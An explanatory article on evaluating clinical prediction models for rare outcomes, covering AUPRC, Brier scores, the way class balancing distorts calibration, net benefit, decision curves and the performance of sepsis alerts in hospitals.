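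Results from Andersen and colleagues show how AUPRC can mislead when models are compared across datasets with different class balance. Of the models they trained on unbalanced data, the one for patients with sepsis has the highest AUPRC, 0.97, and the lowest AUROC, 0.70. It predicts survival using only age, sex and the number of sepsis episodes. Because 92.6% of the patients survived, a random ranking would have an AUPRC of about 0.93. In the same study, a model that predicts death within 48 hours in intensive care has an AUPRC of 0.43 and an AUROC of 0.89. It separates its two classes much better, but its positive class is the rare one, which lowers its AUPRC.

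If death were the positive class and the ranking were reversed, the sepsis model's AUROC would still be 0.70, but the chance level for its AUPRC would fall to about 0.07. Anyone who reports AUPRC should therefore say which class is positive and how common it is.

### The Brier score

Statisticians like the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted risks, because it is strictly proper, meaning that the true probabilities score better on average than any other predictions. It also depends on both ranking and calibration, so it can reflect calibration errors, which AUROC and AUPRC do not measure.

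Its trap is that a rare outcome makes almost any cautious model look excellent. Give every patient a predicted risk of 1% when the base rate is 1%. The 1% who have the outcome each contribute 0.99² and the others each contribute 0.01², so the score is

0.01 × 0.9801 + 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.0099

A model that predicts the base rate π for every patient has a Brier score of π(1 − π). This score is 0.25 at a base rate of 50% but close to the perfect score of 0 when the outcome is rare, even though the model cannot distinguish one patient from another.

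The sepsis model's Brier score of 0.067 is similarly misleading, because predicting a 92.6% chance of survival for every patient would score 0.0685. The scaled Brier score corrects for this by dividing the model's score by the score of that constant prediction and subtracting the result from 1. It is about 0.02 for the sepsis model, where 0 means no better than the constant prediction and 1 means perfect.

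Scaling the Brier score can also reverse a comparison. ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.133 in the validation data of Van Calster and colleagues, about four times the intensive care mortality model's 0.034. When scaled against the constant prediction (higher is better), ADNEX scores 0.47 and the mortality model about 0.23, assuming that the mortality model's test data had the same base rate as its whole dataset.

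The constant prediction can also be used to check published numbers. Andersen and colleagues report that 9.6% of weeks had too much low blood sugar in people with type 1 diabetes, so the constant prediction would have a Brier score of 0.087. Their best model has a worse score, 0.138, even though it is close to calibrated. A calibrated model cannot do worse than the constant prediction on the same data, so either the test set had a much higher base rate than 9.6% or one of the figures is wrong.

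Even after scaling, the Brier score gives equal weight to every risk threshold between 0 and 1. For cardiac arrest, the useful thresholds are probably all below 10%, so nine tenths of that weight falls on thresholds too high to be useful. Flores and colleagues propose a variant of the log score, another strictly proper measure. Their variant averages performance only over a range of base rates that the user considers plausible, and it can weight false positives and false negatives differently. It relies on sensitivity and specificity being the same across populations, as do projections of PPV to other base rates.

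### Scores at a fixed operating point

Another approach is to fix one metric at a required level and report a second. An evaluator might set the threshold so that the model detects 95% of positives and then report specificity or PPV. RARE25 used this design, reporting PPV at 90% recall. Specificity is better for comparing results from test sets with different base rates, and PPV for describing the workload at a particular base rate.

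*Benchmarking Chest X-ray Diagnosis Models Across Multinational Datasets* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) originally ranked eight models by the sum of AUROC and AUPRC. The current version covers ten models and 12 datasets from six countries, and its main score is specificity at 95% sensitivity. Xu and colleagues chose this score to reflect screening and rule-out, where the priority is to miss few abnormal scans and the benefit is that radiologists have fewer normal scans to check.

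By this measure, the best models reach a specificity of only about 0.37, so they would clear 37 of every 100 negative scans and send the other 63 to a radiologist. Their PPV at the same threshold is 0.18 to 0.19. These figures imply an average base rate of very roughly 13%. At a base rate of 1%, the same error rates would give a PPV of about 1.5%. In the first version, the leading model's mean AUROC was 0.82 on public data and 0.95 on private hospital data, which seems much closer to clinical use. The private datasets also changed between versions, so the choice of score does not explain the whole difference.

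A fixed operating point also has drawbacks when positives are few. With 20 positives, 95% sensitivity means missing exactly one, so a single patient's score sets the threshold. Xu and colleagues included every dataset-finding pair with at least one positive. With only one positive, reaching 95% sensitivity requires detecting that case, which makes the sensitivity 100%. They give confidence intervals for every result and warn that thresholds chosen retrospectively may need recalibration before clinical use.

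Van Calster and colleagues make a more basic objection to minimum sensitivities. The threshold needed to find, say, at least 90% of cancers depends on the model and the population, and so does the number of false alarms. At the same sensitivity, the cardiac arrest model has about eleven times as many false alarms per true alarm at a base rate of 1% as at 10%, and a rule that fixes sensitivity accepts both, whether or not the extra alarms are worth it. The objection is weaker when the requirement comes from outside the evaluation, for example from a screening programme that has already decided how many missed cases it can tolerate.

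### Which measures the guidance recommends

Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 measures against two criteria. A measure should be proper, meaning that a wrong model cannot score better on average than the true probabilities. It should also either describe statistical performance alone or account properly for the consequences of wrong decisions. Seventeen measures met both criteria, fourteen met one, and F1 met neither.

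Their worked example shows why the first criterion matters. ADNEX underestimated risk in the validation data, which contained 23% more cancers than it predicted. Recalibration improved the Brier score from 0.133 to 0.118 and left AUROC and AUPRC unchanged. At the 10% threshold, however, F1 fell from 0.82 to 0.76 and balanced accuracy from 0.80 to 0.70. The recalibrated risks were higher, so more women crossed the threshold, including many with benign tumours. A researcher choosing between the two versions by F1 would have kept the miscalibrated one.

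For models that support medical decisions, they recommend reporting four things:

- AUROC
- a calibration plot, which compares predicted risks with observed frequencies
- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit across a range of reasonable thresholds
- a plot of the predicted risks, separately for patients with and without the outcome

The journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), keeps the same list. Sensitivity and specificity can be reported together, as can PPV and NPV, but only as descriptive measures. The Brier score is acceptable and is more useful for comparing models on the same dataset. Van Calster and colleagues call AUPRC "inadvisable" because it ignores true negatives and so mixes a judgement about how much different errors matter into what looks like a measure of ranking.

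This is stricter than the position of McDermott and colleagues, who keep AUPRC for a narrow set of uses and do not object to reporting both areas. The two groups agree that a rare outcome does not by itself make AUROC misleading, and that AUROC is not enough on its own. Van Calster and colleagues add that no AUROC is high enough to show that a model is useful. Their advice does not cover tasks such as finding lesions within a scan, where true negatives cannot be counted because there is no fixed number of places without a lesion. Specificity and AUROC cannot be calculated in the usual way for these tasks, so precision and recall may be the only options.

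## How does balancing the training data change the predicted risks?

A model trained on balanced data overestimates risk for ordinary patients by an amount that can be calculated from the class ratio. This section covers the case where researchers balance only the training data and test patients keep their natural base rate.

### The shift from undersampling

Among 10,000 patients with the same age, diagnoses and laboratory results and a true risk of 5%, 500 are positives and 9,500 are negatives. If the base rate in the whole dataset is 1%, there are 99 negatives for every positive, so undersampling to equal classes keeps one negative in 99. All 500 positives in this group remain, along with about 96 negatives. The outcome now occurs in 500 of the 596 remaining patients, so a model that fits the balanced data perfectly will predict a risk of 84%.

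In general, let *p* be the true risk and *b* the fraction of negatives kept. The odds of the outcome are *p*/(1 − *p*), or positives divided by negatives. Undersampling leaves the positives alone and multiplies the negatives by *b*, so it multiplies the odds by 1/*b*. On the log-odds scale, this adds the same amount for every patient:

log-odds in balanced data = true log-odds + ln(1/*b*)

With *b* = 1/99, the shift is ln 99, or about 4.6. Written as a risk, the balanced model reports

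*p*ᵦ = *p* / [*p* + *b*(1 − *p*)]

| True risk | Risk reported after balancing from a 1% base rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.5% | 33% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 5% | 84% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 50% | 99% |

Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi (2015) derived this relation from Bayes' rule in *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?*, assuming that every negative is equally likely to be kept. If someone mostly discards the healthiest patients, *b* differs from patient to patient and no single shift applies.

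Because balancing shifts the log-odds by a constant, it widens the gaps between similar risks when the true risk is below about 9% in this example, and narrows them above that. Patients with true risks of 10% and 50% may need very different care, but the balanced model predicts 92% and 99%. The order of the patients doesn't change, so the AUROC doesn't either, and a researcher who checks only AUROC won't detect the distortion.

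### Oversampling and class weights do the same

Oversampling repeats positives instead of removing negatives. If each positive appears 99 times, the group with a true risk of 5% contributes 49,500 positive rows and 9,500 negative rows, so its share of positives is again 84%.

Class weights give the same answer. Suppose positives have weight *w* and the model reports a risk *q* for everyone in a group whose true risk is *p*. The average penalty is

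−[*wp* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*)]

and the value of *q* that minimises it is *wp*/(*wp* + 1 − *p*). With *w* = 99 and *p* = 5%, that is 84%. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, accordingly treats reweighting, duplicating and deleting cases as ways of carrying out a single operation, which is to change the effective number of negatives.

In logistic regression, the predicted log-odds are an intercept plus a weighted sum of the patient's measurements, so the shift affects only the intercept. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, used this result to study wars between countries. If π is the base rate in the population and *s* is the share of positives in the training sample, they subtract

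ln{[(1 − π)/π] × [*s*/(1 − *s*)]}

from the fitted intercept. The formula also covers partial balancing. Raising the share of positives from 1% to 20%, for example, shifts the log-odds by about 3.2.

### Recovering the true risk

Solving the undersampling formula for *p* gives the inverse:

*p* = *b p*ᵦ / (1 − *p*ᵦ + *b p*ᵦ)

This turns the 84% back into 5%. For oversampling and class weights, *b* is 1 divided by the number of copies or the weight.

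Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, derived how the probability estimated by a resampled model relates to the one a clinician wants. Models trained on balanced data and used without correction, which they call "naïve", estimate the wrong quantity, so more training data brings their predictions closer to the wrong value. They propose a plug-in correction and tested it in simulations and on data from the International Stroke Trial, using logistic regression and tree-based models. The naïve models were very poorly calibrated, while the corrected ones were generally much better calibrated and ranked patients equally well. They conclude that random resampling is hard to justify when the aim is a calibrated risk.

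The inverse formula is exact only if the resampling was random within each class, the balanced model's risks are correct for the balanced data, and the model is used in a population with the original base rate. The second condition is the hardest to meet. If the model reports 90% for patients whose correct risk in the balanced data is 84%, the formula gives them a risk of 8.3%, which is two thirds higher than the correct 5%.

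In *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) simulated cases with known risks averaging about 2% and gave the balanced model different kinds of error. The correction formula recovered the true risks exactly when the balanced model was perfect. When the model's estimates were too close to 0 or 1, the corrected risks were wrong by 2.4 percentage points on average, more than the average risk itself.

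The alternative is to learn the correction from data that still have the natural base rate. Platt's scaling fits a logistic regression that predicts the outcome from the model's output. Phelps and colleagues proved that if this input is the predicted probability, the method cannot correct even a perfect model trained on undersampled data, because the true log-odds are linear in the model's log-odds, not in its probability. In the simulation, using the probability as the input severely underestimated the risk of the cases most likely to have the outcome, and using the log-odds largely solved the problem. For the model whose estimates were too extreme, a flexible curve fitted to the log-odds of 100,000 cases reduced the average error from 2.4 points to 0.05.

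### Calibration intercept, slope and curve

Statisticians summarise miscalibration with two numbers, both estimated on test patients. Let *L* be the log-odds of a patient's predicted risk.

The calibration intercept is the value of *a* in a logistic regression of the outcome on the test set,

log-odds of outcome = *a* + *L*

with the coefficient of *L* fixed at 1. An intercept of 0 means that the average predicted risk matches the observed frequency. A negative intercept means that the predictions are too high on average, and a positive one that they are too low.

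The calibration slope is the value of *c* in a second regression that estimates the coefficient as well:

log-odds of outcome = *d* + *cL*

A slope of 1 is ideal. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, which is the usual sign of overfitting, and a slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough. For example, suppose a model has a slope of 0.5 and its 1% predictions are correct. Patients given a 10% risk actually have a risk of about 3.2%, and those given a 0.1% risk have a risk of about 0.3%.

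Ideal balancing produces a calibration slope of exactly 1 and a calibration intercept of −4.6 from a base rate of 1%, or −2.2 from 10%. In simulations by van den Goorbergh and colleagues, balanced logistic regression models had median intercepts of −4.5 or lower at a base rate of 1% and −2.1 or lower at 10%.

Looking at the slope alone is therefore dangerous, because a model that predicts a risk of 84% for patients whose true risk is 5% can have a perfect slope. Stevens and Poppe (2018), in *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration*, examined 40 papers that used the slope and found that 30 explicitly interpreted it as a measure of calibration. Van Calster and colleagues regard the intercept and slope as only a partial assessment of calibration, even when reported together.

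A calibration curve plots predicted risk on the horizontal axis against observed frequency on the vertical axis, usually after smoothing. A well-calibrated model follows the diagonal, and where the curve lies below the diagonal, the model overestimates risk. After ideal balancing from a 1% event rate, the curve stays near the bottom of the plot, reaching only 5% observed frequency at 84% predicted risk, and then climbs steeply. If a model's average predicted risk is right but its calibration slope is below 1, the curve starts above the diagonal and ends below it. When the outcome is rare, a good model predicts a low risk for nearly every patient, so the plot needs a magnified view of the bottom left corner. The difference between 1% and 3% is barely visible on a scale from 0 to 100%.

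King and Zeng showed that logistic regression fitted to a limited sample without balancing tends to underestimate rare events because its intercept is too low, and more so when positives are few. For a simple model with 2,500 patients and a base rate of 1%, their approximation puts the error at about 0.02 on the log-odds scale, so a true risk of 1% would be predicted as 0.98%. Balancing the same data would raise the intercept by 4.6 on that scale.

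### Why real balancing does more than move the intercept

The algebra describes a model that learns the balanced data perfectly, but real models learn from a finite sample. Each balancing method changes that sample differently.

Undersampling discards information. When predictors are weak, the sampling variance of a logistic regression coefficient is roughly proportional to 1/(number of positives) + 1/(number of negatives). This sum is 0.040 with 25 positives and 2,475 negatives, but 0.080 with 25 of each, so the variance doubles. The noisier coefficients make predictions too extreme, and the slope falls below 1. In the simulations of van den Goorbergh and colleagues, some undersampled models had 24 predictors and only about 50 patients. Ordinary logistic regression failed there because a combination of predictors could separate the two classes perfectly, which drives the predicted risks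 towards 0% and 100%. The inverse formula leaves risks of 0% and 100% unchanged. A ridge penalty, which shrinks the coefficients, kept the typical slope close to 1, but the slope varied widely between samples.

King and Zeng recommend collecting only a sample of negatives when each one costs money to collect. Even then, they suggest collecting more negatives than positives, up to roughly two to five times as many. If negatives cost nothing, they advise collecting all of them. A hospital that already has the records saves very little by deleting negatives.

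Oversampling by copying positives can cause overfitting, as Chawla and colleagues saw in decision trees. If a tree must have at least 20 cases in each final group, one positive copied 99 times can fill a group alone, and the tree can then report a risk of 100% for anyone who resembles that patient. Copying can also weaken other protections against overfitting. If researchers tune a ridge penalty by cross-validation after copying, the same patient appears in both the fitting and the checking portions, so a penalty that is too weak will look adequate.

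SMOTE also changes the distribution of the positives. Suppose a blood marker follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both classes and averages 0 in negatives and 1 in positives. With a base rate of 1%, a patient whose marker is 4 has a true risk of 25%. Blagus and Lusa showed that interpolation can reduce the variance of the positives by a third. If the synthetic positives still follow a bell curve, a flexible model trained on them will learn that risk peaks at a marker value of 3 and then falls. Applying the inverse formula then gives the patient at 4 a risk of about 4%. More data won't correct this, because the synthetic positives have the wrong distribution. Near 0, where most patients are, the learned risk rises too steeply, which pulls the calibration slope below 1.

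Interpolation creates impossible values, such as 1.5 papillary structures. A flexible model may also learn that fractional values mean "positive", a rule that never applies to a real patient.

In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) tested the inverse formula on gradient boosting models, which combine many small decision trees, trained on data resampled with SMOTE. Expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted risk and observed frequency across ten bands of risk, was 0.090 before the correction and 0.096 after it. Isotonic regression, which learns a rising step function from held-out data, reduced the error to 0.026. Liu suggests the formula didn't help because SMOTE distorts the distribution of the positives.

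That distortion is real, but Liu's figures suggest another cause as well. Gradient boosting had an error of 0.082 before any resampling, which the formula cannot remove. SMOTE also barely raised the predicted risks. On a dataset with a base rate of 1.4%, the error after SMOTE was 0.019, averaged over gradient boosting and random forests, so the average predicted risk can have been only about two percentage points too high. It would have been far higher if the predictions had fully reflected the shift. Subtracting a shift that the predictions don't reflect makes the risks too low.

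Tree models can resist the shift because a tree that splits until each final group contains only one class gives the same answer whether a positive counts once or 70 times. This would explain why class weights hardly changed the calibration of Liu's tree models, while Probabl's *Miscalibration caused by data points reweighting*, a worked example in code, shows that a class-weighted logistic regression is badly miscalibrated. Liu concludes from the mild effect of class weights that the harm comes from altering the data and not from rebalancing the penalty, but the algebra doesn't support that as a general rule.

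Undersampling produced an error of 0.395 on the same dataset with the 1.4% base rate. Liu attributes this mainly to the small training set of about 50 cases, because a control model trained on a balanced random subsample of that size did equally badly. But the control was also undersampled to equal classes, so it cannot separate the effect of losing data from the effect of shifting the log-odds. Raising the base rate from 1.4% to 50% is large enough a shift to cause most of the error on its own.

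Correcting the intercept is not enough when balancing has changed the slope. In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) recalibrated a range of machine learning models by estimating a new intercept, but this did not always remove the miscalibration caused by balancing.

### Balancing is a way of moving the threshold

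A balanced model predicts a risk of 50% when the true odds equal *b*. Because *b* = π/(1 − π) when the classes are equal, the true risk at that point is the base rate, π. In the ideal case, a threshold of 0.5 on the balanced model therefore flags the same patients as a threshold at the base rate on the unbalanced model. With a base rate of 1%, both flag everyone whose true risk is above 1%.

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues found nearly the same thing in their ovarian tumour data. They used a threshold of 0.5 for the balanced models and 0.192, the share of malignant tumours in the training set, for the unbalanced ones. Across all the models, sensitivity was between 69% and 75% and specificity was between 74% and 78%.

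Balanced accuracy is highest when the threshold equals the base rate, π. Flagging a positive raises sensitivity by 1 divided by the number of positives, and flagging a negative lowers specificity by 1 divided by the number of negatives. Flagging a patient with risk *p* therefore raises expected balanced accuracy when *p*/π is greater than (1 − *p*)/(1 − π), which simplifies to *p* > π. *On the Statistical Consistency of Algorithms for Binary Classification under Class Imbalance* (2013) proves that, under mild conditions, two methods approach the best possible balanced accuracy as the sample grows: setting the threshold from the data and training with a balanced penalty.

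Clinicians rarely want to maximise balanced accuracy. By Elkan's theorem, multiplying the number of negatives by *t*/(1 − *t*) before training makes a cut-off of 0.5 on the new model correspond to a threshold of *t* on the original one. For the 10% threshold that many surgeons use for ovarian tumours, this means keeping one negative in nine, whatever the base rate. Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and applying the threshold to the predicted risks, so that a clinician who prefers 5% or 40% does not need a new model. In the ovarian data, balancing to equal classes and using a cut-off of 0.5 is equivalent to using a threshold of 19.2% on the original model. That implies accepting about four unnecessary operations for each cancer treated, whereas surgeons who use 10% accept nine.

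## How does the base rate decide whether a model helps patients?

The cardiac arrest model flags 1,070 of 10,000 patients, and 80 of those flagged go on to have an arrest. The model helps if the benefit of 80 early warnings outweighs the harm of 990 needless alerts. Choosing a risk threshold implies a judgment about how the two compare.

### The trade-off behind a threshold

Suppose that treating a patient who has the outcome does an amount of good *B*, and treating one who does not have it does an amount of harm *H*. For a patient with risk *p*, treatment does more good than harm on average when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, or equivalently when the odds *p*/(1 − *p*) are greater than *H*/*B*. At the threshold *t* the two sides are equal, so

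*H*/*B* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

At a 10% threshold the ratio is 1/9, so surgeons who use that threshold accept up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. The number rises to 19 at a 5% threshold and 99 at 1%.

Few doctors think in terms of risk thresholds, but most can say how many patients they would treat to help one. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers, and diagnostic tests* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) gives the example of men with raised PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer. A urologist who would biopsy at most 10 such men to find one aggressive cancer has a threshold of 10%, and one who would biopsy at most 20 has a threshold of 5%.

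### Net benefit

Net benefit uses the same ratio to convert false positives into true positives. If TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives among *N* patients,

net benefit = TP/*N* − (FP/*N*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

A 5% threshold means staff would answer 19 false alarms to catch one arrest, so the arrest model's 990 false alarms offset 52 of its 80 true ones. The net benefit is +28 per 10,000 patients, which is as good as finding 28 arrests with no false alarms, so the alert is worth using. At a 10% threshold, staff would answer only nine false alarms per arrest. The 990 false alarms then offset 110 true ones, and the net benefit is −30, which is worse than having no alert.

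Written with sensitivity, specificity and the base rate π, the formula is

net benefit = Se × π − (1 − Sp) × (1 − π) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Net benefit cannot exceed the base rate, π, as *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) notes, so a perfect model for an outcome with a base rate of 1% has a net benefit of 0.01, or 100 per 10,000 patients. This limit matters when the model needs a costly test. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many patients a doctor would test, at most, to find one case if the test were perfect, and subtracting 1 divided by that number from the net benefit. For a doctor who would order at most 30 MRI scans per cancer, the deduction is 0.033. At a base rate of 1%, this is more than the highest possible net benefit, so scanning everyone could never be worthwhile for that doctor.

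Net benefit is positive when TP/FP is greater than *t*/(1 − *t*). TP/FP is the PPV expressed as odds, so the PPV must exceed the threshold *t*. The arrest model's PPV is 7.5%, so the alert helps at a threshold of 5% and harms at a threshold of 10%. The next table keeps the model's sensitivity (80%) and specificity (90%) and changes only the base rate.

| Base rate | PPV | Net benefit per 10,000, 5% threshold | Net benefit per 10,000, 10% threshold |
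|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.9% | −12 | −71 |
| 1% | 7.5% | +28 | −30 |
| 2% | 14% | +108 | +51 |
| 50% | 89% | +3,974 | +3,944 |

At a 10% threshold, the alert breaks even at a base rate of about 1.4%. The same software with the same error rates could therefore help patients at a hospital with a base rate of 2% but not at one with a base rate of 0.5%.

### Decision curves

Clinicians disagree about thresholds, so Vickers and Elkin proposed in *Decision curve analysis* (2006) that researchers calculate net benefit over a range of them. A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold. It also shows two strategies that need no model. Treating no one has a net benefit of 0 at every threshold. Treating everyone finds all the positives but makes every negative a false positive, so its net benefit is π − (1 − π) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive only when the threshold *t* is below the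 base rate π.

For the arrest example, with a base rate of 1%, some points on the three lines are:

| Threshold | Treat everyone | Follow the alert | Treat no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +90 | +79 | 0 |
| 0.5% | +50 | +75 | 0 |
| 1% | 0 | +70 | 0 |
| 5% | −421 | +28 | 0 |
| 10% | −1,000 | −30 | 0 |

All counts are per 10,000 patients. The alert beats treating no one at thresholds below its PPV of 7.5%. It beats treating everyone at thresholds above the risk among unflagged patients, because those patients are then not worth treating. Of the 8,930 unflagged patients, 20 have an arrest, a risk of 0.22%. The alert is therefore the best of the three strategies at thresholds between 0.22% and 7.5%. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) also explains decision curves in terms of PPV and calibration.

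When the base rate is high, a model often has to do better than treating everyone if it is to help patients. In an invented example from Vickers and colleagues, 25 of 100 men have aggressive prostate cancer, and a new marker is positive in 72 men, including 22 of the 25. Of the 28 men with a negative marker, 3 (10.7%) have aggressive cancer. At a 10% threshold, biopsying all the men has a net benefit of 16.7 per 100, slightly more than the 16.4 from biopsying only those with a positive marker.

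When an outcome is very rare, all the useful risk thresholds are tiny. *Identifying key risk factors for intentional self‐harm, including suicide* studied people prescribed opioid agonist treatment (medicines such as methadone) and plotted thresholds from 0% to 0.6%. The model did about as well as screening everyone at thresholds up to 0.06%, and better above that. At a threshold of 0.15%, it identified 69% of the people who harmed themselves within 30 days. A clinician who uses that threshold accepts about 666 unnecessary screenings for each necessary one, which might be reasonable for a short conversation but not for a hospital admission.

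A perfectly calibrated model cannot do worse than either default strategy if the clinician flags everyone whose predicted risk is at or above the threshold *t*. Everyone flagged then has a risk of at least *t*, so PPV is at least *t*, and everyone left out has a risk below *t*. If the arrest model is calibrated, it does harm at a 10% threshold only because its alert cut-off is lower than 10%. Raising the cut-off to 10% would remove the harm, although the few remaining alerts might bring little benefit.

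### How a balanced test set hides the harm

When an evaluator keeps only 100 of the 9,900 negatives, the arrest alert raises 80 true alarms and about 10 false ones. At a 10% threshold its net benefit is then (80 − 10/9)/200, or +0.39 per patient, compared with −0.003 in the hospital, where all 9,900 negatives are present.

On the balanced set, the threshold hardly affects the alert's net benefit, which is 0.397 at 5% and 0.394 at 10%, and stays positive at every threshold a clinician might reasonably choose. The comparison with treating everyone is also misleading. At a 10% threshold, treating everyone has a higher net benefit than the alert on the balanced set, at 0.44, so an evaluator who plotted the full decision curve would conclude that all patients should be treated. In the hospital, treating everyone is by far the worst of the three strategies.

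Some researchers divide net benefit by the base rate so that a perfect model scores 1. This standardised score still depends on the base rate, and the alert scores 0.79 on the balanced set but −0.30 in the hospital. The evaluator has to use the hospital's base rate in the formula instead of the test set's. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) extends decision curves to case-control studies, where researchers choose the numbers of positives and negatives.

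### A 10% threshold on a model trained on balanced data

Balancing the training data can harm patients even if the test data keep their natural base rate. If that rate is 1%, balancing multiplies the predicted odds by 99, so a patient with a predicted risk of 10% has a true risk of about 0.11% (odds of 1 to 891 instead of 1 to 9). Clinicians who use their usual 10% threshold believe they are accepting nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, but for patients at that threshold they are accepting 891.

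How many patients this affects depends on how the risks are spread. Take the blood marker from the SMOTE example, which averages one standard deviation higher in positives than in negatives and so has an AUROC of 0.76. Two models learn the relation between marker and risk perfectly, one from balanced data and one from the natural data. For 10,000 patients and a 10% threshold, the results are:

| Strategy | Positives treated (of 100) | Negatives treated (of 9,900) | Net benefit per 10,000 |
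|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 100 | 9,900 | −1,000 |
| Model trained on balanced data | 99.6 | 9,456 | −951 |
| Model trained on natural data | 2.9 | 19 | +0.8 |

The balanced model leads to treatment for more than 95% of patients. The other model does no harm but barely helps, because the marker is weak and few patients have a risk above 10%.

The harm comes from reading the balanced model's output as a risk. A hospital would avoid it by choosing its cut-off based on the PPV in its own patients. The distortion is smaller at higher base rates but can still matter. In the ovarian tumour data of van den Goorbergh and colleagues, models trained on balanced data had negative net benefit at thresholds of 30% and above.

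### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, an electronic health records company, sells a sepsis model that scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. A 2021 validation of the model's first version covered 38,455 hospitalisations, about 7% of them with sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites an AUROC of 0.63, a sensitivity of 33% and a PPV of 12% from that validation. The model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and staff would have had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

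Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using this version by August 2025, and evaluates it on 227,091 hospital encounters (visits or stays) at four US health systems. Dutta and colleagues ran it on 198,494 encounters at a fifth health system, with scores hidden from staff. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) studies 31,951 hospitalisations at a sixth, using the version without local retraining.

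| Evaluation | What counts as one case | Base rate | PPV | Flags per true case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 validation, version 1 | Hospitalisation | 7% | 12% | 8 |
| Dutta and colleagues, version 2 | Encounter | 2.9% | 11% | 9 |
| Tuttle and colleagues, version 2 | Hospitalisation | 3.3% | 14.5% | 7 |
| Wong and colleagues, version 2 | Encounter | 1.8% to 6.4% | 13% to 26% | 4 to 8 |
| Wong and colleagues, version 2 | Prediction, next 12 hours | About 0.6% (implied by the error rates) | 3% to 5% | 21 to 35 |
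| Tuttle and colleagues, version 2 | Prediction, next 8 hours | Not stated | 4% | 25 |

The new model is much better than the first version, but the PPV that Dutta and colleagues found for it is no higher than the first version's in 2021. The new model flagged 82% of the sepsis cases and 19% of the other encounters. At the 2021 study's base rate of 7%, those rates would give a PPV of about 24%. Sepsis was less than half as common in the newer data, which largely cancelled the improvement.

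PPV depends on specificity as well as the base rate. Among the sites that Wong and colleagues studied, MetroHealth in Cleveland had the lowest base rate (1.8%) but a PPV of 20%, while the University of Michigan had a base rate of 4.1% and a PPV of 13%. They set the cut-off at each site to detect 60% of sepsis cases, and specificity was 96% at MetroHealth and 83% at Michigan. MetroHealth's patients were probably easier to classify, since more of its sepsis cases began in the emergency department.

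PPV also changes with the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues applied three common definitions to the same encounters, and the base rate ranged from 1.2% to 2.9%. PPV was 11.4% with the definition used to train the model and 6.8% and 5.9% with the other two.

A 5% risk threshold might suit an alert that only asks a nurse to check on the patient. The model's PPV is well above that threshold per encounter (11% to 26%), but at or below it per prediction (3% to 5%). An alert that prompts doctors to start antibiotics would need a higher threshold. In the decision curves of Dutta and colleagues, the model had a net benefit only at low thresholds, where false positives do little harm. Hospitals also cannot apply a risk threshold directly to the score, because a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. Across the sites that Wong and colleagues studied, the score that gave 60% sensitivity ranged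 from 14 to 37.

Many hospitals mute repeat alerts for several hours to reduce the burden on staff. In Wong and colleagues' data, an eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts, but PPV stayed low. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same rule, the per-prediction AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. They suggest that early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have come closer to the onset of sepsis.

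*AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study of 2,080,765 encounters at 15 Danish hospitals. Researchers compared a machine learning model with NEWS, a score that nurses calculate from vital signs, for predicting death within 24 hours. The model correctly identified at most 1.9 more deaths per 10,000 patients than NEWS overall, but 78.1 more per 10,000 among patients whose NEWS was 7 or higher. Few patients on an ordinary ward die within a day, so even a much better model can identify few additional deaths there.

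*AI Triage Catches Deterioration But Triggers False Alarms* (2026), another summary by the same author, covers a review of triage software for emergency departments. Per 10,000 visits, the software could prevent 12 to 38 missed critical illnesses but cause 45 to 120 more false escalations. If the low ends of those ranges go together, and the high ends do too, there are three or four false escalations for each extra case caught, and the software is worth using at any threshold below about 20%. These figures come from modelling, not from observed hospital outcomes.

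### Objections to net benefit

Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) argue in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* that nobody can act on a predicted risk without some threshold, even though critics call the threshold subjective. If no one knows whether a man's predicted 40% risk of cancer is high or low, the model cannot guide a decision. Researchers need only a plausible range of thresholds, such as 5% to 20% for a prostate biopsy. If one strategy is best across the whole range, the exact value doesn't matter. Vickers and colleagues also warn against using the curve to choose a threshold, which should come from the harms and benefits of treatment.

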